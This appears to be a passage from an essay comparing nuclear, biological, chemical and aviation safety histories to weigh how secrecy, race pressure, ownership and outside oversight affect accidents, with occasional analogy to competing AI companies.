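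About two million people lived near Three Mile Island, and the NRC estimates that the accident gave them an average dose of 1 millirem (0.01 millisieverts), a sixth of a chest X-ray. Their combined dose was about 20 sieverts, which would eventually cause about one cancer death on the usual assumption of 0.05 deaths per sievert. The NRC has an interest in a reassuring answer, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible effects. The main reason the harm was so small was the thick, sealed concrete building around the reactor, which Hanford's reactors did not have.

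President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported within seven months. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures, including training that left the operators unprepared. The industry had already been warned in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut the cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged his colleagues to send customers clearer instructions, but nobody did so before the accident at Three Mile Island. No secrecy law prevented them, so an open industry can also fail to tell operators what they need to know.

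### Utilities that inspect each other

In 1979 US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, so the private industry borrowed some of its discipline from the Navy.

INPO sends experts, many of them from other utilities, to review each American reactor about every two years. Some 13,000 people have taken part, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The review reports are confidential. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst in a closed session once a year. A poor rating also raises a plant's insurance premiums. Some members resisted for the first five years, according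 to slides from the think tank CSIS.

The utilities put up with this because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulators against all of them. The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, judges the self-regulation a surprising success. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

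No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this, because the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Peer pressure also worked slowly without the regulator. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and a scathing assessment by INPO helped push out the company's leaders.

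Both kinds of oversight nearly failed in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run for several weeks past the date by which the agency wanted similar plants inspected. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed largely to spare the company expense.

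INPO is also weaker evidence for competition than it first appears, because most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices. One utility could teach another how to avoid a shutdown without losing a customer. AI companies sell to the same customers, so they would give up much more by sharing similar lessons.

The newer reactor companies do compete for investors and for the first orders. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and most have not built a reactor yet. The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong.

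### Who pays for a meltdown

Some supporters of private development argue that companies take care to avoid accidents they must pay for. Nuclear power is a poor example of this, because Congress capped the companies' liability before the industry really existed. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage to the public, the government covered another $500 million, and the operator owed nothing beyond that. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of enormous claims, which was keeping private firms out.

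The limit is now much higher, and the industry has replaced the government as the payer for large reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of insurance. If the damage exceeds that, each of the country's 95 large reactors owes up to $165.9 million. The most that victims can collect without a new decision by Congress is therefore

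$$500 + 95 \times 165.9 \approx 16{,}300 \text{ million dollars}$$

An owner with one reactor would pay about a ninety-fifth of the shared part after its own accident, and the other owners would pay the rest. This weakens each owner's incentive to be careful but gives the owners a reason to watch one another. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and dislikes the NRC, argues that this arrangement led the utilities to create INPO. He is probably only partly right, because the shared payment in 1979 was just $5 million per reactor, which must have worried the utilities less than the public turning against every plant.

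According to a National Academies study, utilities cannot see the risk as the public does because their financial exposure is limited. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $973 million and took 12 years. The owners also lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. So the companies had a strong reason to protect their own property, but a much weaker one to guard against an accident that would ruin a region.

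The weapons plants had even less financial reason to be careful. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* explains that the original law also capped weapons contractors' liability at $500 million, and that the government covered that amount itself. The government still pays for its contractors' accidents, although it can now fine them for breaking safety rules.

### Fukushima

Japan is a test of the argument about liability, because its law puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes for an accident. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private utility, owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes.

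In 2002 a government panel assessed the chance of great earthquakes off the Fukushima coast. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used that assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO did not build defences against a wave that high or move its backup power.

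The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest that the American Atomic Energy Commission had shared. Japanese regulators told operators they need not plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits. The threat of liability therefore gave the company a reason not to admit a danger, contrary to the argument for markets.

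Unlimited liability also means little when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion. The Japanese government rescued TEPCO and took majority control in 2012, and the Diet's commission thought the company had always been run on the assumption that the state would take final responsibility.

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four TEPCO executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen, but the High Court overturned the award in June 2025 (Hasegawa and Gardin, 2025). The criminal case ended in acquittals. Courts have also tended not to hold the state liable, reasoning that the accident might have happened even if the state had ordered precautions. In September 2026 an Osaka court applied that reasoning while ordering TEPCO to compensate 103 evacuees, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay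 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

TEPCO's failure at Fukushima is harder to excuse because the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely. Onagawa belonged to another private utility under the same regulator. Its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea after one engineer insisted on high ground.

Officials responded badly, but faster than at Mayak. They ordered the first evacuation less than seven hours after the earthquake, when only a fifth of the people in the host town knew of the accident. Some evacuees moved into more contaminated areas because nobody gave them the radiation measurements.

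### Chernobyl

Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but it had more in common with the weapons plants than with Three Mile Island. The state owned it, had no domestic competitor and kept its reactors' defects secret. The reactors were RBMKs, a type Soviet engineers had developed from their plutonium reactors.

In an RBMK, graphite keeps the chain reaction going, while the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reaction speeds up when the water boils away at low power. The control rods were also defective, because each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod went in, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could speed up the reaction for a few seconds instead of slowing it.

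On 26 April 1986 the staff at Chernobyl ran a safety test at low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged, and the reactor, which had no full containment building, exploded.

The designers already knew about the rods. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, by the plant's present operator, Chornobyl NPP, tests in December 1983 had documented the effect at a plant in Lithuania and in Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. A reactor at Leningrad had gone through very similar conditions in 1975, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Leningrad belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons and Chernobyl to the energy ministry, and the two ministries did not properly share the lessons.

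After the Leningrad accident, the authorities added a rule that operators must shut the reactor down if too few rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the 1986 test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that his staff thought the rule was about spreading power evenly. Nobody had explained that breaking it could make the shutdown button dangerous. Dyatlov went to prison over the Chernobyl accident and had a strong motive to blame the designers. But the international experts who had first put most of the blame on the operators shifted their emphasis away from them in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after more Soviet information came out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes the experts' criticism of poor communication between designers, operators and regulators.

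The Soviet designers' silence about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods resembles Babcock & Wilcox's failure to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse. But American investigators made that failure public within months of the Three Mile Island accident, and utilities changed their training, while the Soviet account of the rods took years to come out.

About 30 workers and firefighters died in the Chernobyl accident and its immediate aftermath. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, also reports some 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal, and about 350,000 evacuees. Many of the cancers were in children who drank contaminated milk, which officials could have banned at once. Soviet officials announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Lauren Cassidy, a lecturer in German and Russian studies, describes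 East German secret police files that show how Soviet misinformation continued afterwards.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data estimates that civilian nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Coal causes about 24.6, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 2.8. Her nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths were due to the stress of evacuation.

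Estimates put Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths at 4,000 among the most exposed people and as many as 60,000 across Europe. Reactors had generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so even 60,000 deaths would raise nuclear power's death rate to only about 0.64 per terawatt-hour, less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

Nobody can compute deaths per terawatt-hour for the weapons programmes, because their product was plutonium or anthrax rather than electricity. One could divide deaths by tonnes of plutonium, but there is no civilian industry to compare the result with. The number of deaths is also uncertain, and some production figures are still secret.

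The Navy's reactors can at least be compared by years of operation. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one serious meltdown. At that rate, the chance of the Navy getting through 7,700 reactor-years without one would be

$$e^{-7700/5000} \approx 0.21$$

The Navy's reactor safety record is better than that of civilian operators, but luck could explain the difference. Luck is a less likely explanation if one counts the small experimental power reactor near Detroit that partly melted in 1966. Civilian reactors are also much larger, and the Navy's have the advantage of a single owner and trained military crews.

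### The pause in genetic engineering

In the 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered bacterium might spread a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from cancer viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

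About 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of it, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. For the riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations.

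The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. Congress debated several bills to cover companies and passed none, but firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans to the NIH because they wanted to avoid a stricter law and would need federal approval to sell their drugs. Some places made the rules compulsory, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which applied them to everyone in the city in 1977.

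Competition between laboratories soon tested the guidelines. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The next year a Harvard group took its human insulin experiments to Porton Down, Britain's former germ warfare centre, because it needed a laboratory with the strictest containment. Genentech avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

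No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA, but this is weak evidence that researchers handled the hazard well, because the hazard turned out to be small and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. It is stronger evidence that scientists paused some experiments before anyone had been hurt and debated the danger in front of reporters at the Asilomar conference. But the government paid for most of the research and required the scientists it funded to follow its rules, so the case supports open research more than it supports competition between companies.

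Open laboratories still had accidents. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox, almost certainly from a laboratory in the same building, and died. Unlike the officials at Aralsk in 1971, British authorities announced the case and traced hundreds of her contacts. Only her mother caught the disease, and her mother survived.

### Bhopal

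The deadliest accident in this comparison happened at a private company's plant. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked over the Indian city of Bhopal. The Indian authorities have acknowledged more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners claim several times as many. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant, and Indian shareholders, including state institutions, owned the rest.

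Water had got into a storage tank and started a reaction that produced heat and gas. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the tank cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. Managers had switched off the refrigeration months earlier, the scrubber was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare for repairs. The factory was losing money because farmers were buying less of its pesticide than the company had expected, and managers had cut staff and maintenance. Union Carbide has always maintained that a disgruntled worker put the water in deliberately, but sabotage would not explain why none of the three safeguards was working.

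Few people living around the plant knew what it stored. Doctors did not know how to treat the victims, and the plant's medical officer reportedly told them the gas was only an irritant. This closely resembles what happened at Sverdlovsk, although the plant had no state secret to protect.

Union Carbide settled over the Bhopal gas leak for $470 million in 1989. Cleaning up Three Mile Island, which had hurt almost nobody, cost about twice as much. How much a company pays depends on whose property it damages and in which country, so a firm that considers only the money will not give deaths their proper weight.

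The chemical industry responded with its own code of conduct, Responsible Care. The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American companies in the scheme were improving no faster than those outside it. Unlike INPO, Responsible Care had no outside inspections in those years and no real punishment for members who ignored the code.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest example of race pressure between companies. In 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it in 2011, Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time.

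Boeing had promised airlines that 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training. It persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the MCAS flight-control software out of the pilots' manual, without making clear how powerful the software had become. The FAA had also delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The pilots had been trying to counter a system they did not know existed, much as the operators at Chernobyl had not known that their shutdown button could cause a power surge.

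Some weeks later, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It relied on a warning to pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. By then the MAX had had two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights, a rate of about four per million and more than ten times that of the previous 737.

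China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European regulator the day after, and the FAA on 13 March. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and no law capped its losses. Competition had pushed Boeing into the shortcut, but airlines could refuse to fly the plane and foreign regulators could ground it. Nobody outside the Soviet government had that kind of power over Mayak or Compound 19.

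## Was secrecy, racing or state ownership to blame?

The secret weapons programmes combined several features that could each have caused harm, so their accidents alone can't show which feature to blame. A better test is to compare cases that differ in one feature and match in the others. The table below sorts 17 episodes by five features, using these rules:

- Secrecy is high if security rules hid the danger from the people who faced it. It is partial if outsiders knew about the work but security rules hid its designs or faults. A company that simply kept quiet counts as having none.
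- Race pressure is high if a rival or a war made managers hurry or put off a precaution. It is moderate if they had a rival but there is little sign of either, and otherwise it is none.
- The owner is whoever held the assets and gave the orders, so Hanford counts as state-owned although contractors ran it.
- An outside check is strong if an independent body could stop the work and was willing to. It is weak if outsiders could inspect or object but stopped nothing in time.
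- A country counts as a democracy if its voters could remove the government.
- The outcome is the main harm, or the lack of it, whatever the managers intended.

| Case | Secrecy | Race pressure | Owner | Outside check | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition review, 1942–46 | High | High | State | None | Democracy | No harm |
| Trinity fallout, 1945 | High | High | State | None | Democracy | Dust on families who got no warning |
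| Hanford, 1944–46 | High | High | State | None | Democracy | 650,000 curies (24 petabecquerels) of iodine-131 |
| Hanford, 1947–49 | High | Moderate | State | None | Democracy | Under 45,000 curies (1.7 petabecquerels), about a fifth of it on purpose |
| Camp Detrick | High | Moderate | State | None | Democracy | 456 infections and three deaths among staff |
| Windscale, 1957 | Partial | High | State | None | Democracy | Reactor fire, milk ban within days |
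| US nuclear weapons, 1950–80 | Partial | High | State | Weak | Democracy | 32 accidents, no nuclear explosion |
| US Navy reactors | Partial | Moderate | State | Weak | Democracy | No known reactor accident |
| Mayak | High | High | State | None | Dictatorship | Around 100 cancer deaths among villagers |
| Soviet Navy reactors | High | High | State | None | Dictatorship | At least ten reactor accidents |
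| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | High | Moderate | State | None | Dictatorship | At least 66 deaths |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Partial | None | State | Weak | Dictatorship | About 30 early deaths, thousands of cancers |
| US power reactors | None | None | Mostly private | Strong | Democracy | One serious meltdown, almost no harm |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None | None | Private | Weak | Democracy | Three meltdowns, 150,000 people displaced |
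| Bhopal, 1984 | None | None | Mostly private | Weak | Democracy | More than 5,000 deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX | None | High | Private | Weak | Democracy | 346 deaths |
| Genetic engineering in the 1970s | None | High | Mixed | Strong | Democracy | No known outbreak |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, race pressure at Sverdlovsk is listed as only moderate because the United States had publicly given up biological weapons ten years earlier, though Soviet leaders may not have believed it.

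### One feature at a time

Hanford in 1944–46 and Mayak differed mainly in their political systems, and Mayak did far more damage. Its managers let villagers drink from a river that carried undiluted waste. Camp Detrick and Sverdlovsk also differed mainly in their political systems. Detrick's safety staff searched for the causes of infections, while the institute at Sverdlovsk left city doctors to guess at the cause for a week. Dictatorship probably made the harm worse, although the Soviet Union was also poorer, which may explain some of the difference. Dictatorship had less effect on how long people waited for the truth, since Hanford's neighbours waited almost as long as Mayak's.

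Hanford in 1944–46 and Windscale are the best pair for isolating the effect of secrecy. Both were hurried state plants in democracies, and both judged their own safety, but the British public knew that Windscale existed. After the 1957 fire at Windscale, British officials banned the local milk within days, whereas nobody warned the families around Hanford. The comparison slightly favours Windscale, because by 1957 scientists knew that iodine reached people through milk, and Hanford's wartime staff did not. But nobody warned the public about contaminated fish at Hanford in 1954 either, when the staff did understand the danger. So secrecy seems to have done much of its harm after a release, by keeping people from protecting themselves.

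In the table, American nuclear weapons and American naval reactors differ only in race pressure. The armed forces put off fitting safety devices to old bombs, partly because they wanted the money for new ones, while Rickover could be patient. Race pressure probably explains some of this difference. Rickover's personal authority and the fact that his crews slept beside the reactors also explain some of it, but neither is in the table. Disasters also happen without racing. Boeing was racing Airbus when it built the 737 MAX, but TEPCO at Fukushima and Union Carbide at Bhopal had no rival to beat.

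The best comparison for judging the effect of outside checks is between American power reactors and Fukushima, because both industries were mostly private and open and used similar technology. The American regulator shut a plant whose operators slept on duty, while Japanese regulators let operators write the justification for ignoring the risk of a long power failure. The comparison is imperfect because a tsunami hit Fukushima, and the American regulator had its own lapse at Davis-Besse in 2002. Still, TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, had its own warning of a high wave, and a stricter regulator could have made it act.

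No pair of cases in the table isolates the effect of state ownership, because every state-owned case has some official secrecy and every private case has none. Outside the table, the French utility EDF suggests that ownership matters less than secrecy. The state has owned it for most of its history, and it has run dozens of power reactors for decades without an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. The table at least shows that ownership alone doesn't determine safety, since the Navy's reactors were state-owned and safe, while the Bhopal plant was mostly privately owned and its gas leak killed thousands.

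The effect of secrecy is nearly as hard to separate from that of self-regulation. No independent body could check the work in any of the eight cases with high secrecy, probably because inspectors need permission to know that a secret site exists. Only Windscale had no outside check but less than full secrecy, and one case is weak evidence.

The ignition review and the Trinity fallout match in all five features but went very differently. The most likely reason is that the decision-makers shared the danger from ignition but not the danger from fallout. The table has no column for this, though it may matter as much as any of the features listed.

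### Did releases follow the race?

If race pressure caused the haste, managers should have taken more care once the pressure eased. American history offers two chances to check this. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and no country but the United States had an atomic bomb until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Hanford's iodine-131 releases are the best measure of that care, because they depended mainly on how long managers let the fuel cool. The averages below use Heeb's monthly figures up to 1947 and the dose project's yearly totals after that.

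| Period | Situation | Curies a month | Terabecquerels a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1944–April 1945 | War with Germany and Japan | 7,300 | 270 |
| May–August 1945 | War with Japan | 60,000 | 2,200 |
| September–December 1945 | Peace and American monopoly | 70,000 | 2,600 |
| 1946 | Monopoly | 8,000 | 300 |
| 1947 | Monopoly, new civilian managers | 2,700 | 100 |
| 1948 | Monopoly | Under 350 | Under 13 |
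| 1949 | Monopoly until August | 730 | 27 |
| 1950 | Soviet rival | 450 | 17 |
| 1951 | Soviet rival | 2,250 | 83 |

The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany lost. About 95% of the iodine that Hanford released by the end of 1947 left its stacks after April 1945. Most of the increase that spring came from a second chemical separation plant that started up in April, according to the CDC. The figures therefore show that work did not ease off, but not that anyone became more reckless. According to CERN Courier, Los Alamos was in a "race against the clock" to assemble the bombs even as Germany's defeat approached, and few people there questioned whether to go on. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

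The war with Japan was a reason to hurry, because people were dying every day, but it was not a race to build the bomb. CERN Courier notes that it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make one. The race column in the table combines the pressure of war with the pressure to build the bomb first, and only the pressure of war still applied at Hanford in the summer of 1945.

By September Germany was no longer a rival and the war was over, yet releases were at their highest. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* quotes a letter of 23 August in which General Groves told the Army's Chief of Staff that the plans still called for "the production of the maximum number of bombs", with due regard to costs and uranium. That order is enough to explain the haste of managers who kept to a wartime schedule, even without a rival.

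Releases then fell by almost 90% between the autumn of 1945 and the 1946 average. The Army still ran the plant, so the civilian takeover in 1947 can't explain this drop. Heeb notes that one of the three reactors shut down in 1946, but that would cut the iodine by only about a third. Longer cooling must account for most of the rest of the drop. In 1947 monthly releases fell further, from about 6,200 curies (230 terabecquerels) in January to 260 (10 terabecquerels) in December.

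These falls fit the idea that managers take more care again when pressure eases, but other things changed at the same time. Hanford had scrubbers from 1948, and waiting for iodine to decay takes no technology, so *Reconstruction of radionuclide releases from the Hanford Site, 1944-1972* goes too far in saying that the technology for limiting iodine had not been developed before 1950. The National Academies report that cooling times eventually reached about six months, which leaves roughly one part in six million of the iodine. Managers could have begun waiting longer in September 1945 if they had enough room to store the fuel.

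Heeb also mentions a ban on dissolving fuel in the daytime, which began in June 1945, about a month before the Trinity test. So managers were willing to restrict the work even at the busiest time of the war, though the ban only moved the releases to the evening and night.

The return of a rival soon led to the Green Run, which Hanford carried out fourteen weeks after the Soviet test. The Technical Steering Panel's *Source Term Subcommittee* puts the likely iodine release at about 9,000 curies (330 terabecquerels), down from an earlier estimate of 11,000 that was revised after a document turned up. Essentially all the iodine Hanford released in 1949 was released that night.

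In the 1950s, however, Hanford's iodine releases never came close to their 1945 level, even though the Cold War brought six new reactors between 1949 and 1963. *Radiation Exposure from Iodine 131*, a guide for doctors by the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, traces the 1951 peak to May, when the plant's filters were out of service. Once the staff had learned to control iodine, they mostly kept doing so under renewed pressure from the arms race.

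Other hazards grew with the arms race. The Technical Steering Panel reports that radioactivity in the Columbia was highest in the mid-1960s, when eight reactors were discharging into it and running at much higher power than the early ones had. The biggest increase in hazard came from weapons tests. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States tested its bombs on remote Pacific atolls. In December 1950, worried about the war in Korea and the Soviet bomb, it chose a site in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas, although Stafford Warren had advised after Trinity that no one should live within 150 miles of a test site.

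ATSDR estimates that the Nevada tests released 150 million curies (5,600 petabecquerels) of iodine-131, about 200 times Hanford's total, nearly all of it between 1952 and 1957. This is the strongest timing evidence that a foreign rival made American officials accept more risk on other people's behalf. The tests also show that race pressure and secrecy can act separately, because the public knew about the tests, although officials withheld how dangerous the fallout was.

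### A race that was partly imagined

Race pressure depends on what people believe about a rival, and in the Manhattan Project their belief about Germany was wrong for most of the war. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could do. But in August 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged Roosevelt to take up the work, because he believed Hitler would otherwise get the bomb first (Belfield 2022, *Are you really in a race?*).

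Germany considered an all-out effort to build a bomb but decided against it in June 1942. By the end of that year it thought the project unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but FAS (1994) reports that the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission searched captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that there was no German bomb.

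In a Columbia University history paper, Sam Preston (2017) stresses that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. Their evidence came in fragments, so fearing the worst was reasonable. This is a good defence of the decision to start, and Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right at the time, but it is a weaker defence of carrying on at full speed in 1945.

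Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Hanford dissolved its first fuel that same month. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, gave his reasons publicly for the first time. One was a remark Groves made at a dinner in March 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's retelling, Groves said the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote this down four decades later, so the exact words are uncertain. If Groves did think so, at least one senior official had a new rival in mind a year before Germany surrendered.

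According to Belfield, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over this. Secrecy helps to explain why no one else did. Security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues and, according to Belfield, threatened to deport him. The scientists also did not know that officials had discussed Germany as a target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, according to IEER's *Always the target*. But one reader of Belfield's essay replied that Rotblat had acted on information available to everyone at Los Alamos. If so, habit and commitment to the work kept the others there as much as ignorance did.

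Secrecy and racing can't be separated in the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013) says in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the secrecy existed mainly to hide the bomb from Germany, so the race caused the secrecy. The secrecy then made it harder for the people working on the bomb to find out that the race was over.

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, in the late 1950s. Secret forecasts warned that the Soviet Union might have several hundred long-range missiles as early as 1959 and thousands in the 1960s. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, reading secret studies of the danger. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles on one site, against about 40 American ones. Khrushchev had contributed to the earlier overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like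 sausages. Officials classified the new estimate above top secret, so people without access still feared a large Soviet force, and the American build-up continued.

Belfield thinks the false alarms brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and American long-range missiles by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would otherwise have happened. Some of the competition was real, since the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile before the United States did.

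He adds the Soviet biological programme as a mirror image. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the 1972 treaty, so they broke it. Nixon had in fact closed the American programme. Fear was one motive, but Soviet biologists also wanted the money for genetics.

Belfield's readers fairly criticized him for choosing mostly races that turned out to be imaginary. Governments can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Belfield answered that he meant his cases as cautionary tales and had not tried to measure which mistake is more common. So the history gives no reason to assume that a feared rival is imaginary, but it does show how hard it is to stop racing once the fear has gone.

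### How much can so few cases prove?

The seventeen rows overlap, so they are weaker evidence than seventeen independent cases would be. The ignition review, Trinity and Hanford were all part of the Manhattan Project under Groves. Mayak's early reactors owed a good deal to Hanford's because Soviet spies had copied American designs.

Suppose that someone starts out 50% confident that secrecy makes programmes dangerous. Suppose also that there are four known cases, each 1.5 times as likely to turn out as it did if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the cases are independent, the odds multiply:

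$$1.5^4 \approx 5.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{5.1}{1 + 5.1} \approx 84\%$$

But if the cases overlap so much that together they are worth only 1.5 independent ones, then

$$1.5^{1.5} \approx 1.84 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1.84}{1 + 1.84} \approx 65\%$$

The four cases support either near conviction or a modest lean, depending on how independent they are. Under a formula that survey statisticians use for overlapping samples, n cases with an average correlation of r are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Four cases therefore count as only 1.5 independent ones when r is about 0.56. That is a strong correlation, but not absurd for plants that shared a government, a decade and sometimes a blueprint.

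The Soviet cases create the worst overlap between these factors. All four dictatorship cases in the table are Soviet, and the state owned everything in all four. The harm at Mayak and Sverdlovsk may therefore reflect how the Soviet government treated people rather than secrecy. Without the Soviet rows, the remaining high-secrecy cases are all American, and researchers have not been able to tie dozens of deaths to any of them. By contrast, the open, private cases in democracies include Bhopal, with more than 5,000 deaths, and the 737 MAX, with 346.

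Outside the Soviet Union, death tolls support the case against secret state programmes much less than people tend to assume. The remaining evidence is mostly that these programmes imposed risks without consent and hid them. This doesn't mean secrecy is safe, because some harm is hard to count. Hanford exposed thousands of children to radiation when nobody was measuring their doses, whereas investigators can count the dead after a plane crash.

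### Which programmes become known

We mostly know about the secret programmes that somebody exposed. According to the CDC, the government released Hanford's early records in the 1980s only after the public asked for them. Journalists, lawyers and former neighbours have no reason to investigate a secret laboratory that harmed nobody, so it may stay unknown. But a programme that hides its accidents well may also stay unknown. The Soviet outbreak at Aralsk, for example, took 31 years to become public.

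These two kinds of selection push in opposite directions, and another invented example shows by how much. Suppose that people know of three bad programmes and one good one, so that 75% of the known programmes are bad. To estimate the true share, divide each count by the chance that a programme of that kind becomes known. If bad programmes surface 90% of the time and good ones 30% of the time, then

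$$\frac{3/0.9}{3/0.9 + 1/0.3} = \frac{3.3}{3.3 + 3.3} = 50\%$$

If instead bad programmes surface 30% of the time and good ones 90%, then

$$\frac{3/0.3}{3/0.3 + 1/0.9} = \frac{10}{10 + 1.1} \approx 90\%$$

So the four known programmes are consistent with half of all programmes having been bad, or nearly all. Half is probably the better estimate for American programmes since the 1970s, because courts, freedom of information requests and former workers tend to expose the bad ones. For the Soviet Union, nearly all may be closer, because the state could hide an epidemic and advertised its successes. Nobody has measured the rates for either country.

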